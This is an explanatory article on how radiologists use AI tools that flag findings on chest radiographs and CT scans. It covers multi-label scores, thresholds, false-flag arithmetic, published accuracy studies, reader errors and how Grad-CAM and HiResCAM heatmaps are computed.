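# Explaining AI output in radiology: images with several findings, false positives and reader error

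## How a radiologist reads an image with AI assistance

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images and report on them to the doctors treating the patient. A reportable abnormality, such as fluid around a lung, is called a finding, and one image may contain several. Artificial intelligence (AI) software for radiology analyses the same images and flags the findings it detects. Some of these flags are wrong, and the software also misses some findings, so manufacturers add a coloured overlay, a box around the suspicious area or a few words of text to help the radiologist judge the output. Researchers call these aids explanations.

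One of the earliest computer-aided approaches in radiography dates to 1963 (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). Later computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious places on an image, typically for a single disease such as breast cancer. Current software uses deep learning, in which a neural network learns from large numbers of labelled images, and usually checks for many findings at once. A systematic review, *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, found that models for chest images covered 16 findings on average and as many as 124.

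### From acquisition to signed report

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the chest. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam passes from back to front (the posteroanterior view). For those who cannot, a technologist brings a portable machine to the bed and takes the image from front to back (the anteroposterior view). The image goes into the hospital's picture archive and onto a worklist, which many departments read in order of arrival. Radiologists at the Singapore hospital that Sridharan and colleagues studied reported 145,063 chest radiographs in a year. In the study's sample, they spent a median of two minutes on each when working without AI.

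The radiologist opens the image together with the reason for the examination and any earlier images. Louis Plesner, who led a Danish comparison of four commercial AI tools with radiologists, said that everyday interpretation combines these sources and that no AI tool yet did so (*Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America). That has begun to change. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, put into clinical service, that uses the reason for the examination and one earlier study along with the new image.

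Reading an image involves search, recognition and decision, although a practised reader runs them together. In search, the eyes move over the lungs, heart, bones and any tubes. In recognition, the reader notices an abnormality among the surrounding ribs and vessels. In decision, the reader judges whether it belongs in the report. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they looked for lung nodules (small rounded shadows, some of them cancers) and used the recordings to classify errors. They counted a search error if the gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed within that distance for longer. Search accounted for about 30% of the errors, recognition for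 25% and decision for 45%.

These proportions are not settled. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally thought the three errors were about equally common in bone, breast and lung images, and viewing time is only an indirect measure of what the reader was thinking. But on either account, the reader looked at the abnormality in most misses. A box that draws the eyes to the right place therefore helps with only a minority of them. The radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a nodule or a crossing vessel.

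The decisions go into a report. According to the patient guide *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, its main parts are a findings section, which goes through the chest area by area, and an impression, which gives the most important findings, their possible causes and any recommendation. The radiologist signs the report and sends it to the doctor who requested the image. In some hospitals a junior physician writes the draft and a senior one signs it.

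One line of the impression can lead to further tests or treatment. In the guide's examples, a new nodule leads to a chest CT (computed tomography, which produces cross-sectional images), and pneumonia leads to a repeat radiograph after four to six weeks. A suspicious mark on a screening mammogram leads to a recall for more tests. A large pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse) may need a drain within the hour. A false finding leads to the same steps unnecessarily, and Plesner lists the consequences as unnecessary imaging, radiation and expense. The report of a true finding can also arrive too late or go to the wrong team. HSSIB, the body that investigates patient-safety failures in England, describes a 76-year-old woman whose chest radiograph showed a possible lung cancer. The report was ready 12 days after the image and went to the emergency department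 that had requested it, but a cardiac team was responsible for her follow-up.

### One score for each finding

The software behind the flags is usually a multi-label classifier, trained on images that each carry a yes-or-no label for every finding. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a research competition, uses 30 labels, including pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), fracture, central venous catheter and "normal". Commercial lists are often shorter. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely studied product, covers ten findings, and its manufacturer trained it on 262,445 adult chest radiographs, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*.

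Manufacturers do not always publish their designs, but in the standard one, the network reduces the image to a set of numerical features that all the findings share. For each finding, it then computes a separate weighted sum of those features, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the network's weights so that the score for effusion rises on images with the effusion label and falls on images without it, and likewise for every other label. The product may show the score on a scale of 1 to 100 or 1 to 10.

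The AI calculates a separate score for each finding, so a high score for one does not lower the others. A classifier that must pick a single category, such as which digit someone has written, normally divides 100% among the categories, so a higher score for "7" means a lower one for "1". A chest radiograph, however, can show an effusion, a nodule and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) at once. If these score 88, 61 and 74, they are three separate positive results, and the effusion's higher score is no reason to dismiss the nodule.

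Images with several findings are common among ill patients. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) tested a commercial tool called hChestXR on 920 emergency patients in Türkiye who also had a CT scan. The tool scores eight findings, and one of their sample images carries five flags. CT showed a total of 1,232 of these findings in 689 patients, an average of about 1.8 each. Some of that total comes from overlapping labels, since "lung opacity" and "consolidation" can describe the same shadow.

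The AI flags a finding when its score crosses a threshold. The manufacturer of hChestXR set the threshold at 50 out of 100 for all eight findings; other developers choose a separate threshold for each. Lowering a threshold catches more true findings but produces more false flags, and raising it does the reverse. Some systems offer both settings. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* describes a research system with one mode tuned to miss few findings and another tuned to produce few false flags. Because the AI checks each finding separately, adding findings to the list creates more chances for a false flag.

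Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* that the confidence score does not properly reflect the probability that a finding is present, so a score of 60 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance. Scores from different products also aren't interchangeable. The Lunit version in Hong and colleagues' experiment displayed anything that scored at least 15 out of 100, while hChestXR would show nothing at a score of 15.

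### What appears on the screen, and when

The simplest display is a list of flags, with or without scores. AI-Rad Companion, the product evaluated in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, lists its findings in a table with a confidence score from 1 to 10 and marks them on a copy of the radiograph. It hides every finding that scores 5 or less, so the radiologist cannot tell a finding that scored 5 from one that scored 1.

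Most products also show a location. A heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the score for one finding. A box or an outline marks a region without colouring it. Hong and colleagues tested a heatmap that ran from blue for low confidence to red for high, and an outline with the score printed next to it. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the heatmap and the confidence for each finding were the most essential things to show. Some also wanted to know why the software had reached its conclusion, which neither display explains.

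Text is the newest form of output. The model that Huang and colleagues tested wrote a full draft report in a median of three seconds. Radiologists then edited the draft, and for chest radiographs they changed a median of 31 words per 100 generated. In June 2026, the manufacturer Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given Breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for drafting chest radiograph reports. The designation speeds up review but is not clearance.

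AI output can enter a radiologist's reading of an image at four points. In worklist triage, the software moves images with suspected urgent findings up the queue. FDA's *Product Classification* specifies that a triage device gives the reader no other information from its analysis. The software can also show its flags from the start, so that the radiologist searches the image with them in view, or only after an unaided first read, so that the radiologist can compare the result with them. In report drafting, the software supplies text that the radiologist corrects and signs.

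A hospital can use AI both to prioritize images and to help radiologists read them. In the Singapore study, the software sorted the worklist into four levels of urgency, with pneumothorax in the most urgent. When the radiologist opened an image, each finding appeared as a tag with a heatmap and a probability, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Accepted findings went into a structured report that the radiologist could still edit, for example to add a catheter or a bone lesion that the software is not designed to detect.

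### Counting correct and wrong flags

For each finding, an image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the finding is present and whether the software flags it. Damar and Yaman's counts for pleural effusion, with CT as the reference standard, show how the usual measures are calculated.

| | Effusion on CT | No effusion on CT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags effusion | 178 | 30 | 208 |
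| AI does not flag effusion | 39 | 673 | 712 |
| Total | 217 | 703 | 920 |

The software flagged 30 absent findings (false positives, or false flags) and did not flag 39 present ones (false negatives, or misses). Sensitivity, the share of present findings that the software flags, is 178 of 217, or 82.0%. Specificity, the share of absent findings that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 673 of 703, or 95.7%. Prevalence, the share of images in which the finding is present, is 217 of 920, or 23.6%. Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 178 of 208, or 85.6%.

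A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, the positive predictive value, varies more between groups of patients than sensitivity and specificity do. Damar and Yaman included only patients whose doctors had also ordered a CT scan, and they warn against applying their predictive values to ordinary emergency patients, who have fewer findings. Suppose the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reads 1,000 radiographs, of which 50 show an effusion. It would flag 41 of the 50 and about 41 of the other 950, so only about half of its flags would be correct.

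All of these figures depend on the reference standard the researchers use. CT shows small effusions and nodules that no one could see on a radiograph, and Damar and Yaman count a miss whenever the software fails to flag one. The test of the two-mode research system treated such cases as negative, which makes the same software look more sensitive. Sensitivity also depends on whether researchers count individual abnormalities or whole radiographs. In *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021), six readers working without AI had a sensitivity of 83% per abnormality and 80% per radiograph.

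### Errors of the AI, the explanation and the reader

The table covers only the software's errors. Two other things can go wrong between a flag and a signed report, and an invented chest radiograph of a 72-year-old man illustrates them all. He has consolidation at the base of his right lung and a small nodule near the top of his left. The angle between his left lung and the diaphragm is rounded from an old illness. The software flags consolidation, a nodule and a pleural effusion.

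The effusion flag is an AI error, because there is no fluid. This part of the example comes from a real case in the Danish comparison, where the tools mistook the same kind of rounded angle for an effusion in a 72-year-old man, and a CT image showed that there was none. The tools also mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax. The radiologists' reports were correct in both cases, so an AI error need not reach the patient. The AI can also err by missing a finding. Damar and Yaman describe a 58-year-old man with atelectasis (a partly collapsed area of lung) that an emergency physician saw on the radiograph but hChestXR did not flag.

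An AI tool may correctly flag a nodule while its heatmap colours the collarbone. If covering the nodule makes the score collapse but covering the collarbone leaves it unchanged, the classifier relied on the nodule and the heatmap explains the score incorrectly. A radiologist who inspects the coloured area will find ordinary bone and may delete a true finding. An accuracy test that compares only flags with CT results would miss this error because it would count the nodule as a success.

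The consolidation flag is also correct, and its box is in the right place. The radiologist mistakes the shadow for overlapping soft tissue and rejects the flag, which is an error in the reader's response. Hong and colleagues found signs of this error on a large scale. Their software alone detected 81.4% of the significant abnormalities, whereas five trainee radiologists who could see its output detected between 64% and 68%, depending on the display, so the trainees must have rejected many correct marks.

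Readers also err by accepting a wrong flag. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, placed a false box on each of 12 radiographs without a nodule or mass. One radiologist judged seven of the 12 correctly without the boxes and two with them. The other two judged all 12 correctly without the boxes, but with them one judged 11 correctly and the other 10. This pilot study shows that the error occurs and that some readers may be more prone to it than others, but three readers and 12 images are too few to estimate how often it happens.

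How often radiologists overrule the software does not show how often they are right to do so. In the Singapore study, they removed at least one suggested finding from 46.7% of the radiographs and added one to 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take the removals as evidence of active critical appraisal, but they had no CT or other independent check on these images, so the removals may include true findings as well as false flags.

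## How many false flags to expect when one image is checked for many findings

A tool that performs well on every finding can still produce more false flags than correct ones, because most findings are absent from most images. Before installing the tool, a department can estimate the number of false flags from the prevalence of each finding and the tool's sensitivity and specificity for it.

### A worked example with ten findings

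Suppose a tool checks 1,000 chest radiographs for ten findings. Each finding has a prevalence of 3%, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for each. The tool makes 10,000 decisions. In 300 of them the finding is present, and the tool flags 270 and misses 30. In the other 9,700 the finding is absent, and the tool wrongly flags 5%, or 485. Radiologists see 755 flags, of which 270 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 36%.

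For a single finding with prevalence p, the expected number of false flags on N images is N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Prevalence and specificity differ between findings, so a department would calculate this number for each finding and add the results.

Checking ten findings instead of one increases the number of patients who receive a false flag, but it does not change the 36%, because true and false flags both increase tenfold. On a radiograph with none of the ten findings, the tool has ten chances to be wrong. If its errors are independent, the probability that it makes none is 0.95^10, or 0.60, so 40% of these radiographs get at least one false flag. With 16 findings the share is 56%, and with 30 it is 79%. To keep the share at 5% with ten findings, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.5% for each.

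If each finding had a prevalence of 0.3% instead of 3%, only 5% of the flags would be correct.

Raising the thresholds until the specificity reaches 99% would cut the false flags to 97, but it would also remove some correct flags. The number lost depends on how much the scores of present and absent findings overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 73%.

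| | Specificity 95%, sensitivity 90% | Specificity 99%, sensitivity 90% | Specificity 99%, sensitivity 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 270 | 270 | 219 |
| Misses | 30 | 30 | 81 |
| False flags | 485 | 97 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 74% | 69% |
| Radiographs with none of the findings that carry a false flag | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The middle column describes a better tool, and the right-hand column describes the same tool with higher thresholds, which produce 388 fewer false flags but 51 more misses.

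Tests on real images have given similar results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that between 34% and 53% of flags from their two research models were correct, depending on the model and the site. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two commercial tools on 1,707 radiographs from an Ankara hospital and checked the output against CT for fractures, nodules, pleural effusions, pneumothorax and airspace disease (a group of findings, including consolidation, that make part of the lung look denser). Their counts add up to 657 false flags for vendor A's tool (0.38 per radiograph) and 834 for vendor B's (0.49 per radiograph).

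The worked example also has 0.49 false flags per radiograph. But findings were far more common in Ankara, where every patient was ill enough to have a CT scan, so about 68% of vendor A's flags and 59% of vendor B's were correct. The false flags were unevenly spread among the findings. Pneumothorax accounted for 383 of vendor B's 834 false flags, although only 20 pneumothoraces were visible on the radiographs. Vendor B's tool detected 17 of them, so its positive predictive value for pneumothorax was 4%.

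### When false flags fall on the same images

A false flag for one finding probably makes a false flag for another more likely, which the 40% figure does not take into account. A rotated patient or an old scar can distort several scores at once, because the scores are usually computed from the same features.

Such correlation changes the share of radiographs affected but not the expected number of false flags, which is the sum of the expected numbers for each finding, whether or not the errors are related. The table shows this for 1,000 radiographs with none of the ten findings and a specificity of 95%.

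| How the errors occur | Expected false flags | Radiographs affected | False flags per affected radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten always together | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Independently | 500 | 401 | 1.2 |
| Never two on one radiograph | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Correlation between errors also makes the total number of false flags less predictable. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for such a batch is about 22. If all ten errors always occur together, it is about 69, so a department would see many more false flags on some days than on others.

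The department can therefore predict the number of false flags from the specificity of each finding, but not how many patients they will affect. To find that out, it has to run the tool on a sample of its own images and count those with at least one false flag.

### False flags on radiographs with several findings

A 2023 Danish study led by Plesner found that false flags were most common on complicated radiographs. It covered 2,040 consecutive adults (median age 72) who had a chest radiograph at one of four hospitals in January 2020. Two thoracic radiologists decided whether each radiograph showed airspace disease, pneumothorax or pleural effusion, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They could consult the patient's earlier and later images. The researchers used their decisions as the reference standard for assessing four commercial tools (Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgences,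 ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion) and the original reports, which 72 radiologists had written in ordinary practice.

The tools missed about as many findings as the reports did, but most produced more false positives. The table shows the false-positive rates from Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023) alongside the specificity for radiographs with few and many findings. Each range gives the lowest and highest values among the tools.

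| | False-positive rate, AI | False-positive rate, reports | AI specificity, 0–1 findings | AI specificity, 4 or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 13.7–36.9% | 11.6% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.4–2.4% | 0.2% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 7.7–16.4% | 4.2% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

Specificity falls most for airspace disease. Among the radiographs without it, 421 had four or more other findings, and a tool with a specificity of 27% would falsely flag 307 of them. On the 772 radiographs with at most one finding, a specificity of 85%, the lowest in the range, would produce 116 false flags. Testing the same software on mostly normal radiographs would therefore have made it look much better.

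Between 37% and 55% of the flags for airspace disease were correct. For pneumothorax, RSNA reports that 56% to 86% were correct, compared with 96% for the radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* points out that the radiologists had side views of the chest that the tools lacked, in addition to the history and earlier images, so the gap reflects more than skill at reading one image. Manufacturers have also updated their software since, so the figures are best read as describing the tools hospitals could buy in 2023.

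### Why other findings cause false flags

One explanation for the fall in specificity is that one finding can look like another. A 71-year-old man in the Danish study had fibrosis (scarring) in both lungs, and all four tools flagged it as airspace disease. Both make the lung look whiter. An earlier radiograph can show that the scarring is old, but the tools did not use one.

Training may make false flags more common. Effusions and consolidation often occur in the same patients, so a network can reduce its errors in training by raising the effusion score whenever it detects consolidation. This works for most patients, but it makes a false effusion flag more likely when consolidation occurs alone.

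Image quality also contributes to the fall in specificity, because very ill patients often have portable radiographs taken from front to back. In the Ankara study, specificity for airspace disease was 94.8% on ordinary radiographs and 82.1% on portable ones for vendor A's tool, and 94.4% and 86.1% for vendor B's. The Danish researchers also found generally lower specificity on front-to-back images, so their grouping by number of findings partly reflects how the technologist took the image. The published results do not show how much of the fall would remain if image quality were equal.

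Sometimes a tool detects a real abnormality but mislabels it. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* (Ahmed Maiter and colleagues, 2026) compared seven commercial tools for lung cancer on radiographs of 5,235 adults referred by primary care doctors to a hospital trust in Sheffield. Abnormalities other than lung cancer were the most common cause of false positives, accounting for a median of 71%.

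AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes an 86-year-old woman whose radiograph showed a classic sign of cancer. Three AI tools found nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it a segmental collapse, and nothing else in its output suggested cancer. When researchers score each finding separately, such an error counts twice, as a miss for the tumour and a false flag for the collapse.

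The worked example needs correcting because it gave every radiograph the same specificity. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 radiographs are simple, with a specificity of 98% for each finding, and 200 are complicated, with a specificity of 83%. The average is still 95%, but a simple radiograph has 0.2 false flags on average and a complicated one about 1.7. Even if the errors are independent within each group, 18% of the simple radiographs and 84% of the complicated ones have at least one false flag. The same tool could therefore produce many more false flags per radiograph in an intensive care unit than in an outpatient clinic.

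### What overall accuracy leaves out

Reports on AI tools often give overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. In the worked example, the tool is right in 9,485 of 10,000 decisions, an accuracy of 95%, although nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be right in 9,700 decisions, an accuracy of 97%.

The same thing happens with real products. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors of intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on 3,902 head CT scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. Of the patients, 176 (4.5%) had a haemorrhage. Two of the manufacturers asked for anonymity, and the third was Aidoc. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published counts.

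| | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-A | 108 | 105 | 68 | 51% | 95.6% |
| AI-B | 112 | 94 | 64 | 54% | 96.0% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 39 | 17 | 80% | 98.6% |
| First radiologist | 152 | 21 | 24 | 88% | 98.8% |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 176 | – | 95.5% |

The haemorrhage detector AI-A classified only three more scans correctly than software that never flagged anything would have. Its specificity was 97.2%, but haemorrhages were so rare in the sample that it produced about one false flag for every correct one. These detectors each look for a single condition, so the high proportion of false flags here comes from low prevalence alone. A hospital that ran several such detectors on every head scan would get false flags from each of them.

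For a radiologist, it is more useful to compare the extra haemorrhages a tool finds with the false flags it produces. Aidoc's software detected 17 of the 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed and produced 39 false flags, while AI-B detected three and produced 94 false flags. Järlevi and colleagues calculated the combined performance of radiologist and software by assuming that the radiologist would accept every correct flag and reject every false one, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

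Some false flags may be easier to reject than others. Of the 110 structures that AI-A wrongly marked, 85 were the falx (a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain) or a neighbouring venous sinus. Radiologists could learn to expect a mistake there. AI-B's errors were more varied, and the researchers could find no structure or artefact to explain 17 of them. No expert reviewed the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had called negative, so any haemorrhage that everyone missed would not appear in the table.

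Lung cancer is rarer still among patients from primary care. In the Sheffield study, 1.4% of the radiographs showed a tumour that doctors later confirmed as cancer, so software that never flagged anything would have been 98.6% accurate. All seven tools were less accurate than that, at 58.7% to 97.5%. So were the radiologists' reports, at 98.1%, although they identified 59.7% of the visible cancers. Depending on the tool, between 1.5% and 28.4% of flags were correct. At this prevalence, the radiologists also raised more false suspicions than true ones, with about 37% correct, as calculated from their sensitivity and specificity.

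Accuracy also gives equal weight to false flags and misses. Both tools in the Ankara study were 85% accurate for pleural effusion, but vendor A's produced 195 false flags and missed 75 effusions, while vendor B's produced 85 false flags and missed 186. This difference matters to a ward that wants to drain effusions early or a clinic that wants few unnecessary scans.

### Counting false marks by location

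When results are counted per image, a flag can be scored as correct even if the mark is in the wrong place. Järlevi and colleagues counted a scan as positive if a tool found at least one haemorrhage, which is reasonable for an alert but gives the tool no credit for finding a second haemorrhage.

The usual receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has the same limitation. It plots sensitivity against the share of unaffected images that the tool wrongly flags, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Prevalence does not affect this area, so the area can be close to 1 even when many flags are wrong. In the Danish study, the area was 0.94 to 0.97 for pleural effusion, but only 56% to 84% of the effusion flags were correct.

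A free-response ROC curve is based on individual marks rather than whole images. Researchers first decide how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit, for example by requiring its centre to fall inside the lesion's outline. The vertical axis shows the share of lesions the tool finds. The horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per image, which has no upper limit because an image can have any number of them. As the threshold for marking a finding falls, the curve runs up and to the right. A tool is better if it finds more lesions at the same average number of false marks per image.

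*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two AI systems with two radiologists on routine chest CT scans from 102 patients, who had 353 nodules or masses. The AI systems found 80.2% to 89.2% of these and made 5.28 to 7.97 false marks per scan. The radiologists found 90.4% to 94.3% and made 1.61 to 3.56 false marks per scan, so both would appear above and to the left of both AI systems on such a plot. Over the whole sample, the AI systems' rates amount to roughly 540 to 810 false marks, which sensitivity does not measure. The AI systems also did worse on scans with multiple nodules, whereas the radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy ones.

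Curves from two studies are comparable only if both studies count hits and false marks the same way. A looser definition of a hit counts some marks as correct that a stricter one would count as false. Some researchers average false marks over all images and others only over images without lesions. The second method gives a lower figure if false marks are more common near lesions.

### Setting a threshold for each finding

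A threshold fixes one point on either curve, and the best point depends on how harmful the two kinds of error are. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against the correct decision for that image. If the probability that the finding is present is P, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of P × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when P exceeds

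C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed finding and a false flag are equally harmful, the tool should flag a finding when its probability exceeds 50%. If a missed pneumothorax is 49 times as harmful as a false flag, the tool should flag it above 2%. A false nodule flag that sends the patient straight to CT does more harm than taking a moment of the radiologist's time. If a missed nodule is only nine times as harmful as that false flag, the threshold rises to 10%. These ratios are invented, and doctors would have to agree on real ones. Using one threshold for all findings implies that the ratio is the same for each.

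The formula can also be run backwards to find how heavily an existing setting weighs misses against false flags. In the worked example, the higher thresholds removed 388 false flags and added 51 misses, or about 7.6 fewer false flags for each extra miss. They are the better choice only if a miss is less than 7.6 times as harmful as a false flag. In the Ankara study, vendor B's tool found five more pneumothoraces than vendor A's and produced 363 more false flags. A hospital that preferred vendor B's tool for finding pneumothoraces would be treating a missed one as at least 73 times as harmful as a false flag. With only 20 cases, that ratio is very uncertain.

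The last few percentage points of sensitivity tend to add the most false positives. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* describes a tool that separated remarkable from unremarkable radiographs. Its specificity was 52.7% at 98% sensitivity, 47.1% at 99% and 24.5% at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would catch nine more of every 1,000 remarkable radiographs and wrongly flag another 226 of every 1,000 unremarkable ones.

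The cost of a false flag also depends on what happens next. The seven lung-cancer tools in Sheffield added between 10 and 2,039 false positives to those in the radiologists' reports. If each one led directly to a CT scan, the extra cost to the hospital would range from about £1,200 to £244,000. If the flags only moved radiographs up the worklist, the same false positives would cost much less, and a more sensitive tool might be preferable. The choice of tool matters because there was poor agreement between the tools on which patients to flag. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24.

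The cost formula works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that among images assigned a probability of 10%, one in ten has the finding. The score on the screen usually isn't calibrated, so someone has to run the tool on images with known findings and measure how often the finding is present at each score. That frequency also depends on prevalence. Suppose a certain score corresponds to a probability of 20% in a hospital where 3% of radiographs show the finding. In a clinic where 0.3% show it, the same score would correspond to about 2.4%, even if the tool distinguished radiographs with the finding from those without it equally well in both places.

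Thresholds can fail for other reasons when a tool moves to another hospital. At the same threshold, one model that Chapagai and colleagues tested detected 42% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the hospital that supplied its training data and under 1% at another. The Danish researchers concluded that a hospital may need to change the thresholds after installation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. That is not always possible. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues kept the manufacturers' settings because at least one of the two products lacked probability scores or adjustable thresholds.

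Measuring sensitivity for a rare finding also requires a large sample. At a prevalence of 3%, about 30 of 1,000 local radiographs show the finding. If the tool detects 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The 970 radiographs without the finding give a much more precise estimate of specificity. A department therefore needs far fewer radiographs to predict its false flags than to estimate how many findings the tool misses.

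## How heatmaps, boxes and written explanations are made for each finding

A department can estimate how many false flags a tool will produce, but the radiologist still has to decide which flags are false. Heatmaps, boxes and written explanations are meant to help with that decision. They are calculated differently, so a misplaced heatmap and a misplaced box can result from different faults.

### Grad-CAM step by step

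Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the most common way of computing a heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, using ordinary photographs. On a picture of a cat and a dog, it coloured the cat when they computed the heatmap for the "cat" score, and the dog when they used the "dog" score. In radiology, the scores are for findings, so each finding can have its own heatmap.

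The method works on the network's feature maps. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small filters over the picture. Each filter in its last layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, which are high where the filter's pattern appears. One feature map may respond to hazy areas and another to small round shapes. All the findings share these maps but weight them differently. To make a heatmap for one finding, the software goes through six steps:

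1. It takes the finding's raw score, z, before the conversion to a number between 0 and 1.
2. For every position in every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast z would rise if the value at that position rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results.
5. It sets negative values to zero.
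6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

If A_k is feature map number k, Z is the number of positions in it and z_c is the raw score for finding c, the weight α and the heatmap H are

α(c, k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂z_c/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

H_c = max(0, Σ α(c, k) × A_k), summed over all feature maps k.

Before colouring the heatmap, the software usually divides it by its highest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

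The 72-year-old man described earlier has consolidation at the base of his right lung and a nodule near the top of his left. A radiograph shows the patient's right lung on the left of the screen, so the consolidation is at the bottom left of the image and the nodule is at the top right. Suppose the network has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns.

The gradients of the consolidation score over map 1 are 1, 1, 3 and 3, which gives map 1 a weight of 2 for consolidation. Suppose the same calculation gives map 2 a weight of −1. For the nodule score, the weights are −1 for map 1 and 2 for map 2.

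| Position on the screen | Map 1 (hazy areas) | Map 2 (round shapes) | Weighted sum, consolidation | Weighted sum, nodule | Heatmap, consolidation | Heatmap, nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Top right | 1 | 4 | −2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The consolidation heatmap is red at the bottom left and the nodule heatmap is red at the top right, although both come from the same image and the same feature maps.

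Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because negative areas probably belong to other categories, and without this step their maps sometimes coloured more than the target object. But the step also hides evidence against a finding. If a sharp, clear angle beside the diaphragm lowers the effusion score, the heatmap leaves that angle blank, just like an area that had no influence.

The averaging in step 3 can put the colour in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has a value of 6 over the heart and 3 over a hazy patch of lung. The heart has no effect on the score, so the gradient there is 0, while the gradient at the lung patch is 2. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the heart 6 and the lung 3, and the heart turns red. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed multiplying each value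 by the gradient at its own position. This method, HiResCAM, gives the heart 0 and the lung 6.

*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) describes this error in a network that checks chest CT scans for 80 findings. In some examples of hazy lung, Grad-CAM coloured the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs. The researchers suspect that some of the network's features respond to light grey, and the heart is a lighter grey than the lung next to it.

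For networks that end in a single weighted sum, HiResCAM is mathematically guaranteed to colour only the places that raised the score. Many of these networks average each feature map before that sum, which makes the gradient the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. Whether a product's Grad-CAM heatmaps could colour places that did not raise the score therefore depends on the design of its network, and a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer about it.

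### What goes wrong with several findings

Some displays merge the heatmaps for all findings into one. In the worked case, keeping the largest value at each position gives a map with two red areas, at the top right and the bottom left. The radiologist cannot tell from the colours which is the nodule and which is the consolidation. The software also flagged an effusion that this patient does not have. To reject it, the radiologist would want to see what the effusion score was based on, but a merged map does not show that separately.

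Making one map per finding solves this problem but gives the radiologist more images to look at. *Deep learning for understanding multilabel imbalanced Chest X-ray datasets* (2022) describes this kind of display, including an example with separate heatmaps for an enlarged heart, a pacemaker, a previous operation through the breastbone and suture material.

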